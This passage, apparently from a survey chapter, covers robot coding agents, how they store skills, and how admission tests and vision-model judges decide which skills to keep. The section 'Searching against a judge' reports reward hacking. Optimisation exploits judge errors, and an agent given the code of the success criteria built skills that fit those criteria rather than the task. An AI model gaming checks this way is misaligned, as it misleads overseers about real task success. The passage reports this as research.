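| HumanoidArena, a walking robot | 89.8% | 81.9% |

Much of this performance comes from practice. On RoboDojo, the score for plugging in a charger rose from 26% after four practice episodes to 94% after eight. Up to five extra episodes on swapped layouts raised the LIBERO-Pro average to 84.4%.

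However, the two sides had different information. RAX practised each task separately and, on RoboDojo, received the scoring rules. It also had a depth camera, while standard VLAs use only colour images. When the researchers removed depth on three RoboDojo tasks, the programs' scores fell in every comparison, and on two tasks they fell below the best trained network's. The table therefore shows that an agent with depth sensing and time to practise can outperform current networks in simulation, assuming the simulators' success checks are right, but it does not isolate the effect of using code.

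Code does not guarantee robustness, which depends on whether the program measures the thing that changes. RAX's LIBERO programs coped with swapped objects because they located every object again in each episode. The SEAR programs did far worse than a VLA once the camera moved, because they never checked the camera's position.

### Direct control and hybrids

A strong enough model can control the arm directly instead of writing a program. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 22.48% on RoboDojo's 42 tasks this way. At each turn the model saw three camera views and chose where the hands should go next, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.88% with the same interface, but it wrote RHO's programs, so a model can be useful as a programmer well before it can control an arm directly.

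Astra's results varied widely between tasks. On tasks with open-ended instructions, it succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for DM0.5, the best trained policy overall. On precision tasks, it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 17% for DM0.5. In a Mahjong task, Astra picked out the right tile but never completed the task, while the best trained policy succeeded 90% of the time and a RAX program scored 96%. Astra received written task descriptions that the trained policies did not.

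Direct control is also slow. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each. The simulator had to pause during these calls, for nearly three hours in total, whereas a finished program runs without such pauses.

The same evaluation tested a hybrid in which π0.5 proposed each short stretch of movement and Astra either accepted it or substituted its own. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the hybrid succeeded in 48% of trials and Astra alone in 26%. π0.5 supplied about 86% of the hybrid's movement steps. On simpler pick-and-place tasks in another benchmark, Astra succeeded more often alone (98%) than in the hybrid (92%), because π0.5 alone succeeded only 36% of the time and often made poor proposals. A VLA such as π0.5 is worth adding when it is already good at the movement required.

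A program can also share control of a robot with a trained policy. In *RoboArchitect* (2026), a coding agent writes the software around such a policy, and that software determines when the policy moves the robot and when the software sends its own commands. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes two systems, RoboClaw and Harness VLA, that let an agent call vision-language-action models (VLAs) as tools.

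### When a primitive is missing

ProgPrompt's real arm had only one primitive, and no sequence of calls to it could tilt the hand, so the arm could not pour water out of a mug. The mug program's `move_to_pose` function sets the hand's orientation, so a program that calls it could pour.

An agent can often write a missing function if it has access to the level below. HumanoidArena provides no function for walking, so RAX's agents built one from leg positions after measuring how far each step moved the robot. A missing measurement is harder to replace. Without depth measurements, the agents estimated distances by moving the robot a known amount and watching how the image changed, and their scores fell by an average of 17 points. RAX's agents also cannot change the fast controllers that keep a humanoid balanced, so if those controllers respond badly to a push, the agents' programs cannot fix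 the problem.

Code as Policies had no way to report that a primitive was missing. Liang and colleagues assumed that every instruction was feasible, and they could not tell in advance whether a generated program was correct. A request beyond the robot's abilities could therefore produce a program that ran to the end without doing the task. RAX's programs can stop and return control to the agent when perception or planning fails, but only if the code detects the failure.

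## How does a program that worked once become a stored skill?

The twelve-line program that put one mug on one shelf could be stored unchanged, but few later requests would match it. To make it more reusable, a harness has to pick out the part worth keeping, replace the details of that one task with parameters, and describe the result so that a later search can find it. Systems differ in how they divide this work among language models, ordinary software and people.

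### Storing code under a description

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing programs that controlled the character. Players of Minecraft gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. GPT-4 also proposed its own tasks, based on what the character owned, what was nearby and which earlier tasks had succeeded.

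For each task, GPT-4 writes a function and Voyager runs it. Voyager sends error messages and reports from the game, such as a shortage of planks, back to GPT-4, which revises the function. A second copy of GPT-4, the critic, reads a text description of the character's state and judges whether the task is complete. If the critic approves, Voyager stores the function. If the task is still incomplete after four rounds, Voyager moves on to a different one.

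Voyager indexes each function by an *embedding* of its description, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new task arrives, a cheaper model drafts a rough plan, and the software retrieves the five functions whose descriptions best match that plan and the latest reports from the game. GPT-4 can call these functions in its new program, which may also enter the library, so complex skills build on simple ones. The search compares only the descriptions, not the code. If a function described as "pick up a mug" works only on mugs with handles, the search will still return it for mugs without them.

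Removing the critic cut the number of different items that Voyager discovered by 73%, the largest drop from removing any one type of feedback. The critic also determined when to retry a task and when to move on, so this figure doesn't isolate the harm from storing bad functions. The critic sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. This error keeps a working function out of the library, whereas accepting a failed run would add a broken one.

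Wang and colleagues also tested whether the library helped in a new world where the agent started with an empty inventory. The agent made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts with the library, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. It succeeded in only two of three attempts without the library, and needed 36 rounds. Three attempts is a small sample. Minecraft is also much easier to program than a robot, because the software supplied the exact state of the game and ready-made commands for moving and crafting.

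### Extracting what programs have in common

Voyager stores a function for each completed task. The earlier *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) instead searches many finished programs for parts they share, and stores a shared part as a function if doing so makes the whole body of code shorter.

Suppose that five programs contain the same sequence of 12 tokens, the small units of code such as names and brackets. Writing it out every time takes 5 × 12 = 60 tokens. Storing it once as a function and calling it with two tokens each time takes 12 + 5 × 2 = 22. For a sequence of length *L*, used *n* times, with calls of length *c*, the comparison is:

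```
written out every time:   n × L
stored once and called:   L + n × c
```

With the same lengths, storing a sequence that occurs only once would take 14 tokens instead of 12. Storing it saves space if it occurs at least twice.

DreamCoder applies the same principle but measures length by probability, so code that the library makes more likely counts as shorter. It looks for the library that minimises the combined length of the library and every program rewritten to use it. Finding the best rewriting is hard because two programs can do the same thing without sharing any visible sequence of code. In one example there were about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, which DreamCoder represented in a data structure with about a million nodes.

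On 109 problems about lists of numbers, DreamCoder built a library of around 20 functions. It could then sort a list with a program of five calls, which it found in less than ten minutes. Written only in the original primitives, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years. However, each new function also makes searching harder by adding one more option at every step. A neural network that learns which functions suit which problems partly offsets this.

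Shortening programs was safe in DreamCoder because it had already checked each one against examples of the correct output. Compression selects repeated code, whether or not it is correct. If five programs used the mug program's fixed five centimetres, the rule would store that number too.

### Practice followed by refactoring

Tziafas and Kasaei (2024), in *Lifelong Robot Library Learning*, combined a growing library with extracting skills from many programs, and applied both to robot arms. Their system, LRLL, keeps a *library* of Python functions and a *memory* of examples. The library starts with basic functions for moving the arm, working the gripper and recognising objects. Each example in the memory contains an instruction, the code that carried it out and the code that checked the result.

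LRLL learns in cycles, each of which begins with practice in a simulator. A person supplies a few worked examples and some hints about what to explore, and GPT-3.5 proposes variations and combinations of the example tasks. For each proposed task, GPT-3.5 writes one program to control the arm and another that checks whether the attempt succeeded, using the simulator's exact data. LRLL saves successful attempts in its memory, along with their starting states.

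Next comes refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. LRLL groups programs that have the same structure once names and constants are ignored. These two lines, written with functions from the previous section, would fall into one group:

```
put_first_on_second("mug", get_pos("plate") + [-0.10, 0])
put_first_on_second("jug", get_pos("bowl") + [-0.25, 0])
```

GPT-3.5 receives the group and writes a function in which the differences have become parameters:

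```
def place_left_of(item, target, distance):
    """Put item to the left of target, distance in metres."""
    put_first_on_second(item, get_pos(target) + [-distance, 0])
```

Shakey's software also turned names into variables, but it used logical proofs to work out which names had to stay linked. LRLL relies on the examples and the language model's judgement. If every mug in the examples had the same height, nothing in them would suggest making height a parameter.

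LRLL then rewrites the person's examples to call the new functions and replays the cycle's practice tasks with only those examples as a guide. It can drop the saved example for any task that still succeeds. If a task fails, LRLL rewrites its saved example and returns it to the memory. This pruning cut the storage needed for the examples' embeddings to about an eighth. The replay also tests the new functions, but only on tasks from the current cycle, because LRLL clears the saved tasks before the next cycle. A failed task gives the language model another example to follow but does not remove the new function from the library.

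To choose examples for a new request, LRLL looks for ones that are relevant but not all alike. It picks the most similar example first and then scores the others:

```
score = λ × (similarity to the request)
        − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest example already chosen)
```

For example, a user might ask the robot to put a mug on an empty shelf. In this illustration, λ is 0.7 and the similarities are invented. The first example chosen is about a red mug. An almost identical example about a blue mug has a similarity of 0.94 to the request and 0.98 to the first choice, so it scores 0.7 × 0.94 − 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.36. An example about finding an empty shelf has a similarity of 0.75 to the request and 0.40 to the first choice, so it scores 0.41 and is chosen next. The prompt then covers both halves of the request. LRLL lists only the functions that the chosen examples call.

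Tziafas and Kasaei tested which parts mattered by removing them. In the last of four cycles, which involved rearranging several objects, success on new combinations of tasks was as follows:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full LRLL | 70.2% |
| Practice without refactoring | 64.0% |
| Refactoring without practice | 50.0% |
| Fixed prompt, no library | 45.7% |

Averaged over all four cycles, refactoring without practice scored 51.3%, compared with 65.1% for the fixed prompt. With only one example of each kind of task, the model had nothing to compare and tended to write a separate function for each instruction. Full LRLL kept its scores on the previous cycle's tasks but did not improve them. These results come from a simulated tabletop. The system also ran on two real arms, where most errors came from collisions and misidentified objects, but Tziafas and Kasaei report no success rates for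 those runs.

### Skills taught by a person

In LRLL, a program written by a language model decides which attempts succeeded. *Robotic Ultra-Long-Horizon Manipulation Skills via Human-guided Lifelong Code Generation* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes LYRA, a system in which the user decides. The user first describes a skill, such as stacking blocks. The language model proposes a function name and parameters, which the user can change, and sets up a simulated scene. It then writes the function and runs it while the user watches. The user accepts the result, rejects it or explains what is wrong, for example that the robot has to stack all the blocks, not just two. Meng and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that take one to four primitives and trying several variations before accepting a function.

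Later lessons extend the skill. If the user now wants blocks stacked corner to corner, the model can write a new function that calls `stack_blocks`, or add a branch to the existing one:

```
def stack_blocks(blocks, start_pose, style="aligned"):
    if style == "corner":
        ...    # new code
    else:
        ...    # original code, unchanged
```

LYRA prompts the model to preserve what the function could already do, then reruns the function on the earlier tasks. Instructions alone would be weak protection. For instance, a small change to shared code above the branch could make the function fail on both kinds of stack.

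LYRA retrieves past examples by the similarity of their instructions, and functions by the similarity of their descriptions. It puts the ten closest examples in the prompt but includes only the headers of the functions, so the model relies on each description being accurate. Searching by similarity often misses skills that a large task needs. For example, "build a house" requires "align two blocks at a fixed distance", but the two phrases have few words in common. The user can therefore add a hint that names a useful skill, or stop and teach a missing one.

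The house needed 12 skills, seven of them new and five from earlier lessons. The skills are functions that call one another, and the finished plan uses more than 20 primitives. A real robot arm built the house in seven of ten attempts. It also built a temple, which nobody had taught it to build, in six of ten attempts, after up to five corrections.

On six long construction tasks in simulation, LYRA succeeded in 93% of attempts. Success fell to 77% when a language model gave the feedback instead of a person, and to 66% when LYRA filled its prompt with randomly chosen skills and examples instead of relevant ones. Each attempt allowed up to five rounds of feedback, so these figures do not describe a robot working alone. The version with a language model as judge also used the library that people had taught, so the gap between 93% and 77% measures the value of human help during the task, not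 how good a library a language model could have taught by itself.

The experiments do show why a human judge can be worth the effort. In another system that Meng and colleagues tested, a language model approved a Jenga tower whose blocks all pointed the same way, when the layers should have alternated. The success criteria also omitted some things users wanted, such as neatly aligned edges. A round of feedback took 27.6 seconds on average from a human, mostly spent typing, and 17.6 seconds from a language model.

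### Learning from a failure

The functions in these libraries record what to do but usually not what went wrong before. ASPIRE stores the failure as part of the skill. Its coordinating agent assigns each task to a separate coding agent, choosing the order of tasks partly to fill gaps in the library. The coding agents do not see one another's transcripts, so they share experience only through the library.

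Lu and colleagues illustrate the process with a simulated household task in which a robot has to drive up to a radio on a table and pick it up. In an early attempt, the robot never reached the radio. In the trace, the call that locates the radio had returned a position, so perception had worked, but the calls to `navigate_to_pose` had repeatedly returned `PLANNING_ERROR`. The agent checked the target positions in these calls and found them within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, which is inside the margin the path planner keeps around obstacles to avoid collisions.

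If the agent had known only that the task had failed, it might have rewritten the vision prompt or the grasp, neither of which was at fault. Instead it wrote a routine that tries positions on different sides of the radio until one lies outside the margin. From there the robot locates the radio again and picks it up. The resulting skill, condensed here, is a piece of advice about navigation:

```
Problem:   The planner keeps failing near an obstacle because
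           the target is inside the collision margin.
Use when:  Planning errors repeat close to a table or other obstacle.
Repair:    Try other directions of approach around the object,
           then locate it again before grasping.
Origin:    Navigate to a radio and pick it up.
```

Only the last line mentions the radio, so an agent whose robot cannot get close to a sink could use the same advice.

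Sometimes an agent keeps patching an approach that will never work. For these cases, ASPIRE has a search procedure that proposes several programs at once, based on the three best so far and the traces of their failures. It runs them all on the practice seeds and repeats until one succeeds often enough or the allotted rounds run out. The agent then draws lessons from the whole history. A second agent must reproduce a fix before the coordinator stores it. The next section compares this admission test with others.

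ASPIRE keeps its skills in text files, which are indexed and arranged by topic, such as grasping or locating objects. Each entry records the task and seeds it came from and how well the program did on held-out seeds. Once the library is complete, the coordinator can send agents back to early tasks that went badly, since few skills were available when those tasks were first tried. The same format works outside the simulator. NVIDIA's *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, the project's web page, describes an agent that recorded text skills while a real two-armed robot learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The skills included ways to hold two layers still while turning the third and to recover when the cube slipped.

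### Practice before anyone gives a task

ASPIRE learns from tasks that people have set. RATs (Robotics Agent Teams) invents tasks for itself beforehand, so that it already has a library when the first request arrives. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, call this stage play. A language model looks at the scene and suggests several tasks, and two formulas help to choose among them. The first measures novelty:

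```
novelty = average of 1 / √(N + 1)
```

The average runs over every pairing of an object in the task with a skill the task needs, and *N* is the number of times RATs has already tried that pairing. A pairing it has never tried contributes 1, one it has tried three times contributes 0.5, and one it has tried eight times contributes about 0.33. The second formula measures learnability:

```
learnability = 4 × r × (1 − r)
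```

Here *r* is the average success rate of the skills the task needs. Learnability is 0 when those skills never work or always work, and peaks at 1 when they work half the time. RATs multiplies the two numbers, so a task scores high only if it is both unfamiliar and within reach. It also lowers the score of tasks that closely resemble recent failures.

For *r*, RATs uses a cautious estimate of each skill's success rate, the lower end of a confidence interval, so that one lucky success does not make a skill look reliable. At one point in a run, its function for lifting objects had worked in 5 of 12 uses. The raw rate is 42%, but the cautious estimate is 19%. The candidates that remained after a compatibility check then scored as follows:

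| Proposed task | Novelty | *r* | Learnability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the drawer closed | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Lift the tissue box | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

RATs chose the tissue box and failed at it four times. The failures showed that the grasp was off-centre, and an agent drafted a function to correct this.

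During an attempt, RATs uses separate agents to plan the task, write the code, judge each step and diagnose failures. After a success, it extracts functions that could be useful elsewhere. Software checks that each one is valid code, calls only functions that exist and does not duplicate an existing skill. The stored entry contains the code, a description, the conditions it needs, its expected effects, the functions it depends on, its origin and a count of its uses and successes. RATs also draws short text lessons from failed attempts and stores them separately. Every five rounds, another agent merges near-duplicates.

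A label tells the planning agent how far a function has proved itself:

| Label | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | every new function | available, listed after verified ones |
| Verified | at least 3 uses, at least 50% successful | listed first |
| Deprecated | at least 10 uses, at most 20% successful | hidden from planning |

This makes functions easy to add and leaves most of the testing to later use. A function taken from a successful run and a draft that has never run both start as experimental. Even a verified function can still fail often. In the library from the tissue-box example, a function for planning grasps from above was still labeled verified after succeeding in only 4 of 16 uses. A function for pushing drawers shut had worked both times but was experimental because it had not yet reached three uses. All three verified functions in that library had success rates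 below 50%. RATs can demote a verified function after sustained poor results, but its label may be out of date until then. Deprecation hides a function without deleting it. A later section discusses this and other ways to withdraw a skill.

Zhang and colleagues gave RATs 50 rounds of play in LIBERO-Pro's simulated environments, froze the library and tested it on tasks from the benchmark. They also gave the library to CaP-Agent0, the multi-turn system from the previous section:

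| Practice beforehand | CaP-Agent0 | RATs' own agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Random tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Tasks chosen by the formulas | 32.3% | 44.3% |

Random practice added at most two percentage points to the success rate, while chosen practice added eight or nine, so the choice of tasks mattered here. But the team of agents that carries out the tasks made a larger difference than the library did, adding 13 points without any practice.

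On MolmoSpaces, a second set of simulated household tasks, the complete system reached 38%, compared with 21% for CaP-Agent0. The library from LIBERO-Pro also raised CaP-Agent0's average on seven tasks in a different simulator from 40.3% to 49.1%. Lifting an object with two arms improved most, from 10% to 34%, although RATs had practised with one arm. Passing an object between arms fell from 24% to 20%. CaP-Agent0 scored 68.3% on the same tasks in its developers' own tests, so the library may partly have made up for a weaker set-up. On a real robot picking up and placing a cube, the library raised successes from 24 to 31 in 80 trials, a difference that could be due to chance.

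### Code, text or both

The systems differ in what they keep and in how a later task finds it:

| System | Stored for reuse | How a later task finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | functions | similarity of descriptions |
| LRLL | functions and worked examples | similar but varied examples |
| LYRA | functions and worked examples | similarity, plus hints from the user |
| ASPIRE | written advice, some with code sketches | files arranged by topic |
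| RATs | functions, and text lessons from failures | reliability and relevance to the plan |

Li and colleagues count all these forms as skills but do not count written advice as a program. The distinction affects how long a test result stays valid. An engineer can test `place_left_of` by itself in a known scene, and the result will still apply next month if the robot and its other functions stay the same. A test of written advice may no longer apply once the operator switches to another model.

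Text is better than code for recording when a skill applies. Without a comment, a reader can't tell from the number 0.05 in a function that it suits only short mugs. ASPIRE's format has a place for such a condition, and a person who cannot program could read it and object. RATs stores conditions alongside its code. This gives it some of the advantages of both text and code, if the conditions are correct.

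A function can be reused on another robot only if that robot has the same primitives. Meng and colleagues arranged this by giving the real arm's functions the same names and variables as the simulated arm's. Written advice is less tied to particular functions. Lu and colleagues gave skills from a simulated single arm to an agent programming a real two-armed robot with a different set of functions. The agent still had to write and debug new code, but in all three tasks tested, it reached its first success with less computation than without the skills.

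Functions can also call one another, so the house did not require new code for every block. Improving the function that aligns two blocks improves every skill that calls it, and breaking it may cause both the walls and the roof to fail. Correcting a piece of written advice changes only the programs that agents write afterward, while programs already written from the old advice keep the mistake.

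## What test should a skill pass before it is stored?

Suppose an agent turns the last lines of the mug program into a function, `place_on_shelf(item)`, which always lowers the hand to five centimetres above the board before letting go. The function has just put a short mug on a shelf. Before storing it as a skill, the harness can apply an *admission test*. The common tests differ in whether they would reveal that the function fails with taller mugs:

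| Admission test | What a pass shows | Would it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Store whatever succeeded | one run appeared to work | no |
| A vision-language model's verdict | the scene looked right | no |
| Check of simulator state | the objects ended up where the check requires | no |
| Approval by a person | someone found the run or the text acceptable | if that person thinks of taller mugs |
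| Comparison on held-out seeds | the skill did better than the current one from new starting states | if some seeds contain taller mugs |
| Check on several criteria | the skill also has, for example, a stated scope and a way to recover | if the scope has to cover height |
| Formal verification | a model of the plan obeys written rules | if the rules and the model include height |

Even if a judge correctly decides that a run succeeded, the stored skill may work only on short mugs. The judge can also be wrong about that run's success.

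### Judging a finished run

The simplest harness stores any program that succeeded, which can be good enough when later tasks resemble the first. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, one such system, built by Xie and colleagues (2026), raised first-attempt success by 12.5 to 25 percentage points across four agents when they attempted the same tasks from new starting states. ASPIRE's second agent makes a lucky success less likely, but it reruns the repair only on the original task.

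The test also needs a way to check whether the run succeeded. In simulation, this is usually a few lines of code that read the objects' exact positions, and that code can have bugs too. Li and colleagues summarise an audit that Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, which found 22 bugs and four design limitations across seven simulation benchmarks. One check counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin. Other bugs affected the loading of instructions or the starting states. On one group of LIBERO-Pro tasks, the corrections raised one method's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first.

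Such checks can also reject good work. In another analysis from the survey, Chu and colleagues (2026) examined 413 failed runs of one strong agent. In 79 of them, the success check required something the instruction had not mentioned, and in 19 it contradicted the instruction. An admission test built on those checks would reject sound skills. An agent that writes its own check may do even worse. In one SEAR run, a faulty success detector filled the memory with false successes.

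A person can notice faults that nobody thought to check for, such as the misaligned Jenga tower that a language model approved in LYRA's experiments. In *HexaShell* (2026), an agent drafts each skill from the records of earlier runs and marks the evidence for every claim, and a person then reviews the draft. A script also enforces a ban on facts that only the simulator could supply, such as exact object positions or the thresholds of the success check. A skill that relied on such facts could pass every simulated test and then be useless on a real robot. But human reviewers disagree. When three people judged the same 30 simulated tasks that a language model had written for GenSim, a task-generation system in the survey, one passed 80% of them, another 63% and the third 41%.

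### How often vision models misjudge a run

On a real robot, a program can't look up the mug's true position, and human review takes time, so many systems rely on a vision-language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how reliable such models are. It collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots, and kept each source's success or failure labels. Thirteen models then judged whether each attempt had succeeded, based on the instruction and the video or images.

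The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model recognises. Guessing, or giving the same answer every time, scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60 on the hardest assembly recordings. In a wide camera view, the evidence of contact may occupy only a few dozen pixels. In a separate comparison, cropping the images to the decisive region raised Gemini's score from 0.773 to 0.797. The models had no force or sound recordings, which might show contact more clearly than a sharper image would.

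Each of five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below the general model it was built from, some slightly and some clearly. Some sources in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and the thirteen models do not include GPT-6 Astra or its closest rivals, so a judge could now score higher than 0.77.

For a skill library, a *false acceptance* (a verdict of success on a failed run) is usually worse than a false rejection, because later tasks will reuse the faulty skill. Several judges tend to make this error. According to the survey, the evaluator in a system called Thea agreed with the true outcome at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints, and all its errors were false acceptances. The vision model in RoboTwin 2.0, which generates robot training data, passed 61 of 101 failed runs. Navasardyan and colleagues found a possible reason in the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, their second-best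 model. It often identified the doubtful point, such as whether a toy was in the drawer or only at its mouth, and then answered "success" without resolving it. They read only a small share of its errors and offer this as an observation rather than a measurement. Two of the specially trained models had the opposite tendency and called nearly everything a failure.

### What these errors do to a library

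A judge that passes 84% of sound skills and 30% of unsound ones has a balanced accuracy of (0.84 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.77, the same as FailBench's best. The split between the two kinds of error is an assumption. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 candidate skills are sound:

| | Sound | Unsound | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 300 | 700 | 70% |
| Admitted after one verdict | 252 | 210 | 45% |
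| Admitted after two independent verdicts | 212 | 63 | 23% |
| Admitted after two verdicts with the same errors | 252 | 210 | 45% |

The general formula, where *p* is the share of sound candidates, *s* the share of sound ones that pass and *f* the share of unsound ones that pass, is:

```
unsound share of library = (1 − p) × f / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)
```

The share of unsound skills in the library depends heavily on how many of the candidates are sound. If 80% of them were sound, the same judge would produce a library with only 8% unsound skills. For assembly work, a judge that passed 60% of sound skills and 40% of unsound ones would have a balanced accuracy of 0.60. If 30% of the candidates were sound, as before, 61% of its library would be unsound, not much better than the 70% with no test.

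A second verdict removes unsound skills only if it catches errors that the first one missed. If a camera cannot show whether the gripper is touching the mug, asking the same model about the same images again will not reveal it. A second verdict can also make the library worse. If the judge repeats its mistakes about unsound skills but makes random mistakes about sound ones, another round removes 40 sound skills and no unsound ones, leaving half of the library unsound.

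Different models' errors are only partly independent. Of the FailBench attempts that Gemini 3 Flash or Gemma-4-31B misjudged, 27% were misjudged by both. If each model had independently misjudged a random quarter of the attempts, the overlap would be about 14%. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one, at about three times the cost. On contact-heavy assembly, the vote scored 0.55. A gripper sensor or a second camera angle may therefore help more than a second model.

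The calculation also assumes that the verdict applies to the skill itself, but FailBench's models judge single runs. If a skill fails only with tall mugs, even a perfect judge would miss the fault if it saw only the run with the short mug.

### Comparing a candidate with the current skill

A harness has to rerun a skill from other starting states to find out whether it works beyond the run that produced it. *RoboBridge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to written procedures. An agent built on GPT-5.5 reads a procedure and chooses one tool at a time, including a VLA for short stretches of movement. After practice, the agent proposes a revision that adds, replaces or deletes a step. The harness then runs both versions from matching starting states on five validation seeds and keeps the new one only if it does better.

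Removing this comparison lowered success on one set of LIBERO-Pro tasks from 83% to 69%, and on another from 94% to 63%, with 100 trials for each figure. With no skills, success was 21% and 16%. Unscreened skills thus provided most of the benefit, and screening added another 14 and 31 percentage points.

*Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three language-model agents. The Proposer writes programs and suggests skills, using only what the robot could observe. The Verifier also sees the simulator's exact state and diagnoses failures, but its feedback may refer only to things the robot could observe. The Governor decides on each proposed change after 25 validation runs on seeds that were not used during practice. The system first learns short manipulation skills, freezes them, and then learns to combine them into longer tasks.

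With a library learned on 90 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 56.3% of trials on long tasks it had not practised, compared with 2.0% without the library. Success was 43.0% when the system learned without the Governor and 39.0% when it learned without the Verifier, so the Verifier's diagnosis mattered at least as much as the Governor's selection. Part of the Governor's advantage may come from extra simulation, because the version without the Governor skipped the 25 validation runs for each candidate. A fairer comparison would give that version the same number of runs as additional practice.

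Skills that had passed these simulated tests also helped on real robots. On a real arm, He and colleagues measured an average completion rate of 78.75% over four tasks with the full library and 27.5% without it. RoboBridge's transferred skills raised successes on three real tasks from 9 to 23 out of 45 trials, and ten further practice episodes per task raised them to 44. These results measure the effect of each library as a whole, not of the admission test alone.

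*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a review of 124 papers on changing skill libraries, mostly for software agents, also found that the admission step repeatedly affected results. Software agents can often check a new skill with a quick unit test, whereas a robot has to attempt the task.

### How many runs are enough

Comparing two skills on five runs each can easily give the wrong result. If the current skill works 60% of the time, the candidate works 40% of the time, and all outcomes are independent, the candidate will still succeed more often in about 17% of such comparisons. With 25 runs each, this falls to about 6%.

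A harness can demand stronger evidence, but the price rises quickly. One cautious method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured success rate is likely to be from the true one without assuming anything about how the results vary. For *n* independent runs and 95% confidence, the margin is:

```
margin = √( ln(40) / (2n) )
```

For 25 runs this gives a margin of 27 percentage points either way. Reducing it to five points takes 738 runs.

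A *paired* test needs fewer runs because it starts both versions from the same states, so an easy or difficult arrangement affects both equally. Li and colleagues report that Ma and Wu (2026) compared the two approaches in a very simple simulation of a robot pushing an object. A test based on Hoeffding intervals admitted none of 256 policy updates, even with 20,000 trial runs per stage. A paired test admitted 229, with no observed violations. But the paired test held back learning when runs were scarce. With 2,000 runs per stage, the system that used it finished at 59.6% success, while a system that applied no test but rehearsed old demonstrations during each update reached 100%. Rehearsal already protects against forgetting, so there is less for a test to prevent. The result does not show that a robot can safely store unscreened code.

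An experiment by Wei and colleagues (2026), also in the survey, shows the opposite danger. One agent repeatedly revised another's harness, with 100 runs in each round. When the system accepted every revision, success on the training cases rose from 42% to 47%, then fell to 34% by the eighth round. When it accepted only revisions that beat the current version on the same cases, success on held-out cases rose from 51% to 67% over 30 rounds. With only five runs per round, the selected harness finished at 47%, below its starting point, so comparing revisions on too few runs can be worse than making no changes.

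### Searching against a judge

A judge's error rate on an ordinary sample of runs understates the risk of storing a bad skill when an agent keeps retrying until an attempt passes. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task, and the judge passes 30% of failed attempts. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive the judge.

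Search guided by the judge's verdicts amplifies the judge's errors, because it moves towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards. *CriticHack* (Luo and colleagues, 2026), as Li and colleagues describe it, studied a model that scores videos of robot attempts. Given one random success and one random failure, the model scored the success higher 81% of the time. When the robot had failed by handling the wrong object, this fell to 37%, so the model usually scored the failure higher. Training a robot policy to earn high scores from this model raised task success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's success signal also improved task success, with no significant rise in wrong-object failures.

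That experiment trained a neural network. According to the survey, nobody has systematically measured the same effect in search over robot programs, but Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related experiment with stored skills. They had an agent build two libraries of skills and notes for another model to use on RoboDojo. For one library, the agent could read the code of the success criteria, along with the score and the stages each run had completed. For the other, it learned only whether each run had succeeded. On 16 tasks whose criteria did not match their instructions, the model scored 51.6% with the first library and 27.8% with the second. The researchers then rewrote the criteria to match the instructions and rescored the same runs. The scores became 45.0% with the first library and 47.2% with the second, so the first library's whole lead had come from fitting the criteria rather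 than the task.

Even when a program really improves, its remaining failures can be harder for a judge to detect. In another simulated study in the survey, Guan and colleagues (2026) improved a hand-written controller using successes that the simulator had confirmed, which raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among the failures that left the object hovering instead of resting in a tray, a vision model accepted 31.1% before the improvement and 50.0% afterwards, because more of the objects now hung below the tray's rim, where they were harder to see. The total number of accepted failures still fell. A harness therefore needs to measure its judge again on the programs that search has produced, using a check that was not available to the search.

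### Testing beyond the task that prompted the change

Suppose `place_on_shelf` pushes a tall mug into the shelf, and the agent repairs it by raising the release height from five centimetres to twelve. The repair will pass a test that uses only tall mugs, but a short mug will now fall seven centimetres.

In *DynaHarness* (Deng and colleagues, 2026), an agent extended a routine for putting objects into a microwave to every fixture in a simulated kitchen. The change passed a paired comparison, but in the next full evaluation, five groups of runs that involved placing objects on a stove had 79 fewer successes. Those successes returned when the researchers reversed the change. The comparison had missed the damage because it covered too few of the tasks that now depended on the routine.

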